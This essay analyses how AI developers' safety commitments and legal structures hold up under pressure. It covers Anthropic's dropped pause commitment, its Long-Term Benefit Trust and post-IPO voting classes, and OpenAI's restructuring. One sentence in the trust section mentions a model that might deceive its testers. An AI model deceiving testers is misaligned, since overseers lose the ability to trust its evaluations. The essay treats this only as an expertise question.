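People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that nobody raced. If that is right, Anthropic should perhaps act as it wants every company to act. Joe Carlsmith, who left the funder Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic, rejected this idea. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he argued that some developers seem unwilling to join even a coordinated halt, so setting a good example would not influence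 them. Karnofsky also thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. He wrote that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, but he chose not to name them.

Without names, outsiders can't check this. The leading companies may be easier to persuade. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. If both mean it, the two companies are in something close to a prisoner's dilemma, and each has a reason to promise to pause if the other does. The new policy contains some promises of this kind. Karnofsky expects little good or harm from them, because Anthropic can rarely tell how good its competitors' safeguards are. But if Anthropic knows so little about its competitors, it should also be less sure that a pause would hand the lead to someone more reckless.

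Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen", and it kept that sentence in a later version of the policy. The company was acting on a forecast, which is reasonable for a policy about future dangers, but its experience since 2023 had not shown that a pause would backfire.

#### Would anyone listen?

Karnofsky doubts that one company's pause would convince other people of the danger. Convincing them might do more good than stopping that company's work, but he expects a long "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that its models are safe but can't persuade others that they are dangerous. He thinks a developer that paused during this period would look deluded and would help its rivals recruit and raise money. He adds that a call for a truce is more credible from a company that is winning.

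Williams and Freund are more hopeful, and think a pause would have been a credible signal that might have spurred others to act. In February 2026 both views were guesses about politics. There is now more evidence. The huge audience for Jacob Coxon's resignation that September suggests that a warning from inside a developer can reach many people, and some developers paused part of their work later in the year.

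The argument also assumes that a developer that stays in the race will use its influence to push for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund judged that Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own reasoning required. Dario Amodei later called for an industry-wide slowdown, which brought the company closer to what they were asking for.

#### How long is the pause?

Karnofsky argued against a halt that might last for years. His reasoning is much weaker against a pause short enough to leave the developer in the lead, since the developer could keep studying the model in the meantime. So even someone who accepts his whole argument could ask Anthropic to promise a pause of limited length.

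Karnofsky thinks a one-sided pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he objects to promising one now because he doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances in advance. Carlsmith also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or public research. He wrote that he wished he were more confident that the company would do so.

Carlsmith's post explained why he had taken a job at Anthropic. He wrote it three months before the new policy, so it is not a defence of that policy. He joined because he thought Anthropic did more good than harm and that the AI industry would be worse without it. Yet he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and he thought a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence yet. In a footnote, he said he was wary of any case for Anthropic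 that relies on it doing good things that would cripple its business.

That doubt is hard to reconcile with leaving the decision to pause until later. If Anthropic is still careful when it has to decide, flexibility will let it make a better choice than following a rule written in 2023. But flexibility will also let it continue without pausing if it has drifted, whereas a rule might at least have forced an embarrassing public argument.

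### Anthropic could have seen this coming

Critics reply that competition was no surprise. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, it asked what would happen if cautious developers slowed down while others rushed ahead. Its answer, which Karnofsky quotes, was an escape clause that would let a developer continue if it judged the risk from others' work unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. But the developer would have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

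This history supports Karnofsky's claim that he never wanted responsible developers to slow down alone. But it also means Anthropic can't say it discovered after 2023 that it had determined rivals. If a promise to pause lapses under competitive pressure that its designers expected, the critics have grounds to say it was never worth much.

Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous tests looks more like a genuine discovery. Karnofsky admits that he overestimated how much the world would learn from tests of dangerous capabilities. More than nine months after Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards as a precaution, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even from a well-funded randomised trial. This is a good reason to redesign the thresholds but a weaker reason to drop the pause, because cautious rules are also meant for cases where nobody is sure whether a model is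 dangerous.

Defenders answer the charge of a broken promise by pointing out that Anthropic always described its policy as open to revision. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) said risk governance should be "iterative", and Karnofsky had always considered the original a first version. He would have wanted a far less ambitious one if he had known people would treat it as sacred. He also denies that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, since he began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and it took him a year to get it.

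The wording only partly supports this reply. In the same passage of the 2025 version, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had an escape clause in a footnote, but Williams and Freund report that the original covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, the company broadened the clause to cover more ordinary competition.

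Staff's private statements may have mattered more than the footnotes. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards but keep the link between dangerous capabilities and a pause, and that some had chosen careers on that basis. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. The commenters were relying on memory, but Karnofsky accepts in his post that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

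The right to revise is a good answer to the charge that the written policy was a lie, since anyone could read that it might change, but it doesn't help people who relied on the promise. Most readers would assume that the right covered thresholds and test methods, not the main commitment. If a developer can withdraw a promise whenever its leaders think keeping it would be a mistake, outsiders learn what those leaders currently intend but have little protection if they change their minds.

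The promise still had some value, because it pushed Anthropic to build stronger safeguards against misuse. An early advocate argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that such policies reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely, but warned that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. If a promise raises the chance of a necessary pause from 5% to 20%, it is worth having even though the developer will probably break it.

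Williams and Freund thought all along that Anthropic was unlikely to pause. In their view, it could keep its promise to pause and honour it, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Openness has value, but it doesn't replace whatever chance of a pause has been lost. They also named less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

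### Four tests for telling learning from drift

Developers will say that circumstances have changed whether they have learned something or drifted. Four tests help distinguish the two: whether the reason for the change was new, whether the change relieved the developer of a burden, whether it came before the rule began to constrain the developer, and whether the developer replaced what it removed with something equally strong.

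Suppose Calder AI, from the earlier example, has released three models under its thirty-day testing rule, and testers found 50 flaws in its safeguards, 46 of them within the first ten days. In March, Calder cuts the testing period to ten days. Its next model will be ready for testing on 1 April, a rival launched a similar one in February, and the extra twenty days would cost Calder about $40 million in sales. To replace the lost days, it promises to pay testers to keep attacking the model for two months after release.

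Calder's reason for the change is new, because when it wrote the rule it could not have known how quickly testers would work. The rival's launch would not have been a new reason, since Calder always knew it would have rivals. But a new fact also has to support the change. Testers found four flaws after the tenth day, and if one of them would have let a novice make a pathogen, the record supports keeping all thirty days. Calder should publish what the four flaws were.

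The change saves Calder $40 million, which proves little by itself, since a careful developer should drop a useless rule that costs money. But the saving gives Calder's managers a motive to find the evidence convincing, so outsiders should ask for better evidence than they would if the change were expensive. They could ask the testers whether ten days is enough, and check whether Calder has ever tightened a rule at its own expense after learning that it was too weak.

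Calder's timing is bad. It had the figures from its third model last autumn, when no launch depended on the decision, but it changed the rule a few weeks before it would have delayed a product. Karnofsky defends Anthropic on related grounds, arguing that a change at the last moment would have sent rivals a much worse signal.

Changing a commitment early can still be a way to escape it if the developer can foresee the burden. Anthropic's leaders thought that the most demanding thresholds might be two years away or less. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research, although crossing that one required a written case about the risks rather than a pause. The best time to revise a rule is before anyone knows whom it will hurt, but few developers will have a reason to revise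 it then.

The thirty-day rule could stop a launch. Testing after release doesn't have equal force unless Calder also promises to withdraw the model if testers break its safeguards. With that promise, the new arrangement might be stronger than the old one, because testers would have seventy days in all and Calder would have more to lose. Without it, Calder will learn about the model's flaws while customers are already using it.

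The replacements for Anthropic's commitment to pause raise the same difficulty. Karnofsky concedes that embarrassment over a missed safety goal is a weaker incentive than having to stop training. He hopes that more specific and realistic goals will make up the difference, as a runner goes faster chasing a personal best than a world record. Such goals may well get more work out of Anthropic's staff, but they won't keep people safe if safety required meeting the harder target.

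On these facts, Calder learned something real and acted on it at the most convenient moment. It could remove most of the suspicion by giving testers the full thirty days with the April model and starting the ten-day rule with the next model. That would cost Calder the $40 million, but it would make the new rule much harder to mistake for drift.

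## The case that legal structure can hold a developer to its purpose

A developer that writes its own safety policy can rewrite it when convenient and usually give a decent reason. Supporters of legal structure want people who gain nothing from a launch to hold some of the power over the company, so that its managers have to persuade them before dropping a costly promise.

Outsiders can check whether a legal structure could hold a developer to its purpose more directly than they can check a founder's character, because the powers in the structure are mostly written down. They can ask who could stop a launch and who could remove anyone who tried.

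### What Delaware law asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) under Delaware law, as is OpenAI's for-profit business. A PBC's directors must weigh the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

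Delaware law lets directors decide how much weight to give each interest. Their decision satisfies the law if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Owning the company's shares is not by itself a conflict, so a director with a large shareholding can vote on a delay that would lower the share price.

A charter can be stricter than the statute. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, compared OpenAI's charter with Anthropic's. OpenAI's requires directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, while Anthropic's gives directors no specific instructions on how to balance competing interests.

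Only stockholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance these interests. The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires them to own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit far easier to bring. Stockholders now need only $2 million in shares, whereas 2% of the company, at its value after the first day of trading, would be worth about $35 billion, more than any one founder's stake. But the law is much better at protecting directors who choose caution than at forcing them to choose it. A stockholder angry about a delayed product can use the same rule as one angry about a reckless launch, and the directors can answer both by saying they weighed the interests and reached a reasonable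 decision.

The disclosure requirements are similarly undemanding. A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The Delaware Code allows, but does not require, a company's charter or bylaws to call for more frequent reports, publication, or an outside standard.

A PBC can also give up its status. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote of the shares for this, but it repealed that rule in 2020. The section that held the rule, § 363 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2023), now deals with nonprofit companies. Unless a company's charter sets a stricter requirement, the board can now propose the change and a simple majority of the voting shares can approve it.

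xAI gave up the equivalent status in Nevada, where Elon Musk had founded it as a benefit corporation in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that xAI had dropped the status by 9 May 2024. The company had not announced the change. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding purpose.

Nevada's rules differ from Delaware's, so xAI's case does not test Delaware law, but it shows how little benefit corporation status protects when one person controls the company and wants to drop it. Outsiders learned of the change more than a year later, and only because somebody looked up the records. A large listed company could also drop the status if it had the votes, but not so quietly, because it has to tell its stockholders what they are voting on.

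### How Anthropic designed its trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that stockholders would not elect all the directors. The company included an early version, which it called a committee, in its first investment documents in 2021. It spent the next two years revising the design and looking for suitable people, and set up the trust in 2023.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who worked on the trust, explains the mechanism. Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave them to the trust. The shares had very little financial value but let the trustees elect some of the company's directors. At first the trustees could elect one of five directors, and they would gain a second seat and then a third as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within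 four years.

The trust is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law allows people to set up to serve a goal rather than owners or named beneficiaries, and its purpose matches the company's. Anthropic chose the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments. They can ask the company for information, and it must give them advance notice of certain major actions, although it may withhold material to protect customers' confidentiality or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

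The design gave Anthropic and its stockholders three ways to change the trust's powers:

1. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
2. The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the last route a "failsafe", and the required supermajority was to grow as the trust gained power. The company reasoned, sensibly, that nobody had tried this arrangement before and that a badly designed trust could do lasting damage if no one could override it. But the failsafe gave the final decision to the stockholders, whose interests the trust was supposed to balance against the public's. The protection therefore depended on how hard the supermajority was to assemble, and Anthropic did not give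 the figure in its announcement.

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman at the end of Anthropic's first year with the trust, which gave Anthropic good reason to want a failsafe. Investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a company spokesperson said that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even once it had chosen three of the five directors.

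Both answers would have reassured an investor more than a member of the public who hoped the trust would step in. They may also have overstated how much Anthropic differed from OpenAI, since the trust was going to elect most of the board, and a board can replace a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic.

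#### The trust so far

The trust took almost three years to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. It appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and, in April 2026, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors were now in the majority. The following month one director stepped down, leaving six. Business ethics professor Ewan Kingston counted three as the trust's and three as the stockholders'.

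The trust's membership has changed too. Its first trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Jason Matheny, who ran RAND. Both had left by 2026, when Kingston counted only three trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy specialist; and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. Kingston thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but the danger of losing control of AI less well, although Bernanke had endorsed a book about that danger.

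When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Trustees who choose their own successors can preserve a mission after the founders leave, but as members change, the group can also gradually lose the expertise the mission needs. Judging whether a model might deceive its testers takes different knowledge from judging its effect on employment. Outside advisers could provide the missing expertise if the trustees knew when to consult them.

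### Who controls Anthropic since the share sale

Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, plus another $26 billion in a concurrent private sale. The offering also changed the balance of voting power. NDTV Profit and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the voting rules in the company's prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Carries an economic stake |
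| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No economic rights |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven founders run | 50.1% of general votes | A single share with no economic rights |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes Class T directors | A single share with no economic rights |

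General votes cover most matters that go to stockholders, including the election of directors outside Class T. Each founder who stays with the company has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority of them decides how to cast the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. While all seven remain, any four can decide a general vote even if every outside investor opposes them. The founders would keep their 50.1% of the vote even if they sold their ordinary Class A shares. Issuing more shares does not dilute it either, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

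The board has seven seats, and press accounts differ on how many of them the trust fills. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* says it fills four. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News says the trust elects three directors and the other stockholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which AP expects the founders to control.

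The two accounts are compatible if the seventh director is formally one of the trust's four but needs the committee's approval. The prospectus, as AP quotes it, supports this reading because it says the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who form a majority, and "generally" allows for exceptions. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors there, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

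According to AP, the trust has less control than its designers planned. The 2023 design would have let it freely choose three of five directors, a majority. It now freely chooses only three of seven. To choose a fourth, which would give it a majority, it depends on people whom the founders probably control.

The trust may have gained protection from investors in exchange. Under the 2023 rules, enough stockholders could remove its powers even if everyone else objected. NPR reports that dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of stockholders with voting rights, so any one founder could block that.

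Six months before the sale, Fried and Reiter called the old failsafe an investors' "kill switch". If NPR's description covers every route, investors can no longer use it without the founders. If the founders' Class F share counts towards the majority required by the second condition, seven founders who agree already have that majority. If it doesn't, they need to win over employees and outside investors.

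Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once most of them have gone and the Class F share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. A new majority of investors would then need more than one annual election to take over the stockholder-elected seats. If the Class T share passed to someone outside the trust, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but these leave them a great deal of discretion, so they look like a weaker safeguard than the staggered terms.

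### If the trustees wanted a delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a powerful model. The founders want to release it in two weeks, but the trustees have read the test results and want two more months of testing. Press accounts of the company's structure suggest how the dispute could unfold.

1. **The trustees ask.** They can request more information and press their case with the founders and directors. They cannot order a delay, because they don't manage the company. If the founders refuse and nobody else acts, the release goes ahead on schedule.
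2. **The board decides whether to intervene.** It can tell the chief executive to wait, or replace him. That takes four votes if all seven directors take part. The three whom stockholders elect owe their seats to the founders' votes, so the trustees probably need all three of their own directors and the seventh.
3. **The trustees replace directors who disagree with them.** If one of the three sides with the founders, the trustees can remove that person and elect someone else. They cannot do the same to the seventh without the nominating committee. If the seventh director favours the release, they are stuck at three votes to four.
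4. **The founders respond.** If the seventh director backs the delay, the founders have lost the vote. They cannot remove the trust's directors, because the Class F share does not vote on those seats. They could try to dissolve the trust, which needs all seven of them and a vote of stockholders. That would probably take longer than two weeks, and it would turn a private disagreement into a public one.
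5. **Somebody sues.** A stockholder with $2 million in shares could claim that the directors had failed to balance the interests properly. The trustees probably could not bring that claim themselves, because their one share is nowhere near 2% of the company and they can't sell it at any price. A court would be reluctant to second-guess an informed board, whichever way it had voted.

Much therefore depends on the seventh director, and on whether the trustees hear about the problem early. The 2023 rules entitle the trustees to notice of certain major actions, but these might not include a model release. The founders have an advantage because they can get their way by carrying on while others argue.

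Requiring board approval before Anthropic releases a model above a certain capability, as Williams and Freund proposed, would help the trustees more than an extra power to remove directors. The founders would then need four votes to go ahead. The trust's three directors still could not block a release alone, but the seventh director would have to vote for it in person, and the trustees would know when the decision was coming.

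Even if three of the seven founders supported the delay, the other four would still control the Class F share. The three could protect the trust from dissolution, but they could not stop the release unless they persuaded directors or held management jobs that let them delay it.

### What the lawyers and political scientists expect

Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, told NPR that in a fight over an important safety decision, Anthropic's founders and employees could join forces against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". The employees have a financial stake in the company, which NPR estimated at $232 billion across 5,300 staff. Tallarita also expects that if a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will fall and investors will press the company.

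The founders' voting power protects them from part of that pressure, including the takeover bids that Hart and Zingales worried about. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Twitter as an example. He thinks Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they thought he would be bad for public debate. A PBC's directors have legal grounds to refuse such an offer, and nobody can buy a majority of Anthropic's general votes on the market while the founders' special share exists.

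But investors can't directly punish employees for caution either, and employees still care about the share price. In Shive and Forster's pollution study, takeover defences were not associated with cleaner conduct. The founders' special share could protect Anthropic from an unwanted owner but leave it under pressure from its own staff.

Gadinis thinks the trust can only partly hold Anthropic to account. He told AP that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions and would have to take the burdensome step of removing directors, and that they might not be able to remove a majority. He expects the listing to help as well, because a public company faces more questions and has to disclose more. He thinks that could matter as much as the company's other safeguards. It might, but most people who question a listed company ask about its profits.

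Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told AP that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She doubts that people in Silicon Valley, many of whom sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, will ask the right questions about what counts as a benefit. A director can check whether revenue went up but has no comparable measure of whether releasing a model in March rather than May was good for humanity, so two honest boards could reach opposite decisions and both comply with the law.

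#### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter think the people guarding a company's mission might do too much, not just give in, as most critics fear. Their main evidence is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission, and the arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract.

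Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold Unilever securities. The company lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, after which most of the directors who had fired Altman left.

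Two failures are a small sample, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The paper is stronger at explaining why reassuring examples don't transfer well to AI companies. A charitable trust controls Hershey, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, but both need the company's profits to fund their charitable work, so their guardians seldom have to choose between mission and profit. An AI company's guardians might have to make that choice over its most valuable product.

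Fried and Reiter conclude that a kill switch makes guardians less likely to ruin a company and more likely to do too little. They also point out that guardians at one or two companies may achieve little for society, because companies without them will take up whatever profitable work the guarded ones refuse. The same problem limits any legal structure that binds only some companies, but it is a weaker objection to a short delay for testing, which would not give rivals a whole line of business.

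### Structure as cover

Defenders can reply that a legal structure works mainly by protecting a careful chief executive from investors who want him to hurry. Directors rarely need to outvote such a chief executive, so counting votes misses most of the structure's effect. Anthropic emphasised the "legal latitude" that PBC status gives its board to weigh wider consequences when deciding whether to deploy a system. It also warned investors in the prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even at their expense. Anyone who bought shares after that warning has weaker grounds to complain if the company does so.

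The best available example is Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws. Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay its release for several months. The trustees did not need to remove anyone. He added that the company felt it was ahead of its rivals at the time, which made the delay easier to accept.

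This defence is reasonable and fits how PBC law works. But it is hard to know how much the structure contributed to that decision, because founders who agreed with the trustees might have restricted the model anyway. The clearest evidence would be a case where the founders wanted to be careful, investors objected, and the directors cited the charter and refused to give in.

Legal cover helps only a leader who still wants to use it. If the founders drift, their voting rights protect them even from investors who want more caution. The structure would then rely on the trustees' stronger powers, which depend on a seventh director whom the trust cannot freely choose. Anthropic's arrangement therefore protects much better against pressure from investors than against a change of heart among its founders. Many of the pressures towards drift, including the belief that a rival would do worse, can change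 the founders' judgement.

### DeepMind's bid for autonomy

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a separate legal structure for their research, and that one idea was a form that nonprofit groups use. They reasoned that a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

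Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the effort was over. The newspaper reported that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The board could give useful advice, but its members would answer to the company whose power DeepMind's leaders had wanted to limit.

DeepMind had little bargaining power once Google owned it. Anthropic wrote the first version of its trust into its early investment documents, so investors could accept the terms or put their money elsewhere. This difference in timing probably explains much of the difference in outcome, although Google's reasons for refusing are not public.

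DeepMind's failure means that when its leaders disagree with Google about a release, they can argue or resign, but they have no board seats of their own with which to block it. The failure does not show that DeepMind became less careful. Its leaders may have kept their views, and Google might have made cautious decisions for its own reasons.

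## How OpenAI went from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

DeepMind's leaders never got the separate legal structure they wanted. OpenAI began with one, as a charity, but has since renegotiated the balance between its mission and its investors' interests several times. Each renegotiation changed who could overrule whom and what investors were owed.

| Stage | Who could overrule whom | What investors were owed |
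|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The nonprofit's board had the final say over everything | Nothing, since OpenAI had only donors |
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | The nonprofit's board controlled the business and could dismiss its managers | Any profits up to a cap, 100 times the investment for the first investors |
| Board crisis, November 2023 | The board dismissed Altman, but staff who threatened to leave forced his return | No change |
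| First restructuring plan, December 2024 (later dropped) | The company's own board would have run the business, with the nonprofit as a minority shareholder | Shares without a cap |
| Revised plan, May 2025 | The nonprofit would have kept control of the company | Shares without a cap |
| Recapitalisation, October 2025 | The nonprofit appoints and can remove directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. Shareholders can remove some directors by a two-thirds vote | Shares without a cap |

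### Why a charity took investors

OpenAI's founders expected donations to pay for their research, but they badly underestimated the cost of computing power. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general defending the company's restructuring, gives GPT-3 as an example. Developing that model, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as developing GPT-1 had two years earlier.

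In early 2018, Musk, a donor, made the first bid for control of OpenAI. He proposed either taking a majority stake in a new for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Altman and two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, refused. Musk left the board that year.

In 2019, the nonprofit's board set up a capped-profit company. The company adopted the nonprofit's mission, and the board kept control of it. OpenAI announced that it would cap the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. It also warned investors that its duty to the mission came before profit, that it might never make a profit, and that it could put all its cash back into research.

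OpenAI justified taking the money with a version of the entry argument. In its letter, OpenAI claims that without more capital it "would be overtaken by far better funded for-profit enterprises" with no commitment to safe AI. That may well have been true, but OpenAI used the argument in 2019 to defend capped investment and again in 2025 to defend removing the caps.

Nonprofit control also helped OpenAI recruit. A group of former employees, supporting a lawsuit against the company, told a court that it had been "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". OpenAI quoted this approvingly in its letter.

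Microsoft became the biggest outside investor. It invested more than $13 billion from 2019 onwards and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder. Its only formal presence on the nonprofit's board was a nonvoting observer, who stayed for less than a year. But Microsoft built the supercomputers that OpenAI used to train its models.

### The November 2023 crisis

In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors used their most important power and removed Altman as chief executive. They also removed him and Brockman from the board. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details. Investors and staff had no legal right to overrule the directors, but within days nearly all the employees had backed Altman, many had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he had his job back.

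The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the company together without him. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would still have formally controlled OpenAI, but very little of the company would have been left. Microsoft would have gained the researchers without taking on the charitable mission. So even a director who cared only about the mission had a good reason to back down.

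People still disagree about why the staff threatened to resign. The nonprofits and labour leaders behind the petition argued that employees were protecting the value of their shares. OpenAI replied that there was "zero support" for this and no reason to doubt the employees' sincerity. The threat would have had the same effect on the board either way, because the company stood to lose the same engineers.

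The crisis was a clearer test of the board's control than of OpenAI's caution. The directors never said they had dismissed Altman to prevent a particular danger. Staff might have reacted differently if the board had shown them evidence that he was about to release something catastrophic.

OpenAI says the nonprofit came out of the crisis "stronger than ever". Over the following months it added five independent directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. These changes were useful, but most of the directors who had dismissed Altman left, and their successors knew what had happened when the board last tried to overrule him. The new board had as much formal power as the old one, but using it in the same way would have taken a lot of nerve.

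### The plan to end nonprofit control

By late 2024, the capped structure was making it harder for OpenAI to raise money. OpenAI's letter says that many potential investors had declined because they could not buy ordinary shares, and that those who did invest did so on the condition that it change its structure. The Japanese investor SoftBank reportedly approved $22.5 billion on the condition that OpenAI complete its restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

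In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates who had campaigned against the plan, points out that this would have left the nonprofit with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. The nonprofit therefore could not have stopped the company from going ahead with a dangerous release.

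The attorneys general of Delaware and California were obstacles to the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had started a review in October 2024, when news of the plan first came out. Under Delaware law, she represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Rob Bonta of California supervises charities that hold assets in his state, as OpenAI does.

OpenAI gave up the plan in May 2025, writing that the nonprofit would stay in control and crediting civic leaders and discussions with both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) more bluntly described the change as following "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Investors would still get ordinary shares, because OpenAI confirmed at the same time that it would remove the caps.

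The investors' conditions probably gave the attorneys general more bargaining power. OpenAI had to finish restructuring to secure its funding. Either state could have held that up for a long time by suing, and had little to lose from a delay.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the revised plan. In return, they secured the commitments set out in the California Attorney General's signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

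The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to choose who runs the business. Its Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or issue most kinds of new shares that could vote on directors.

Another commitment required the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain criticizes this rule for not clearly covering matters such as lobbying. If OpenAI were deciding whether to fight a proposed safety law, its directors might be free to consider the profits at stake.

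The Foundation also kept its Safety and Security Committee, which can require extra safeguards or stop a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no such power. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

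These protections have some gaps. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution that spells out the committee's authority. The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken the rights attached to those shares, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the change. The agreement does not let him veto the change, though he could go to court.

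Even so, the agreement is much harder to escape than a voluntary safety policy. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework by itself, but it needs California's written consent to end this agreement. The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

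#### The wording of the mission

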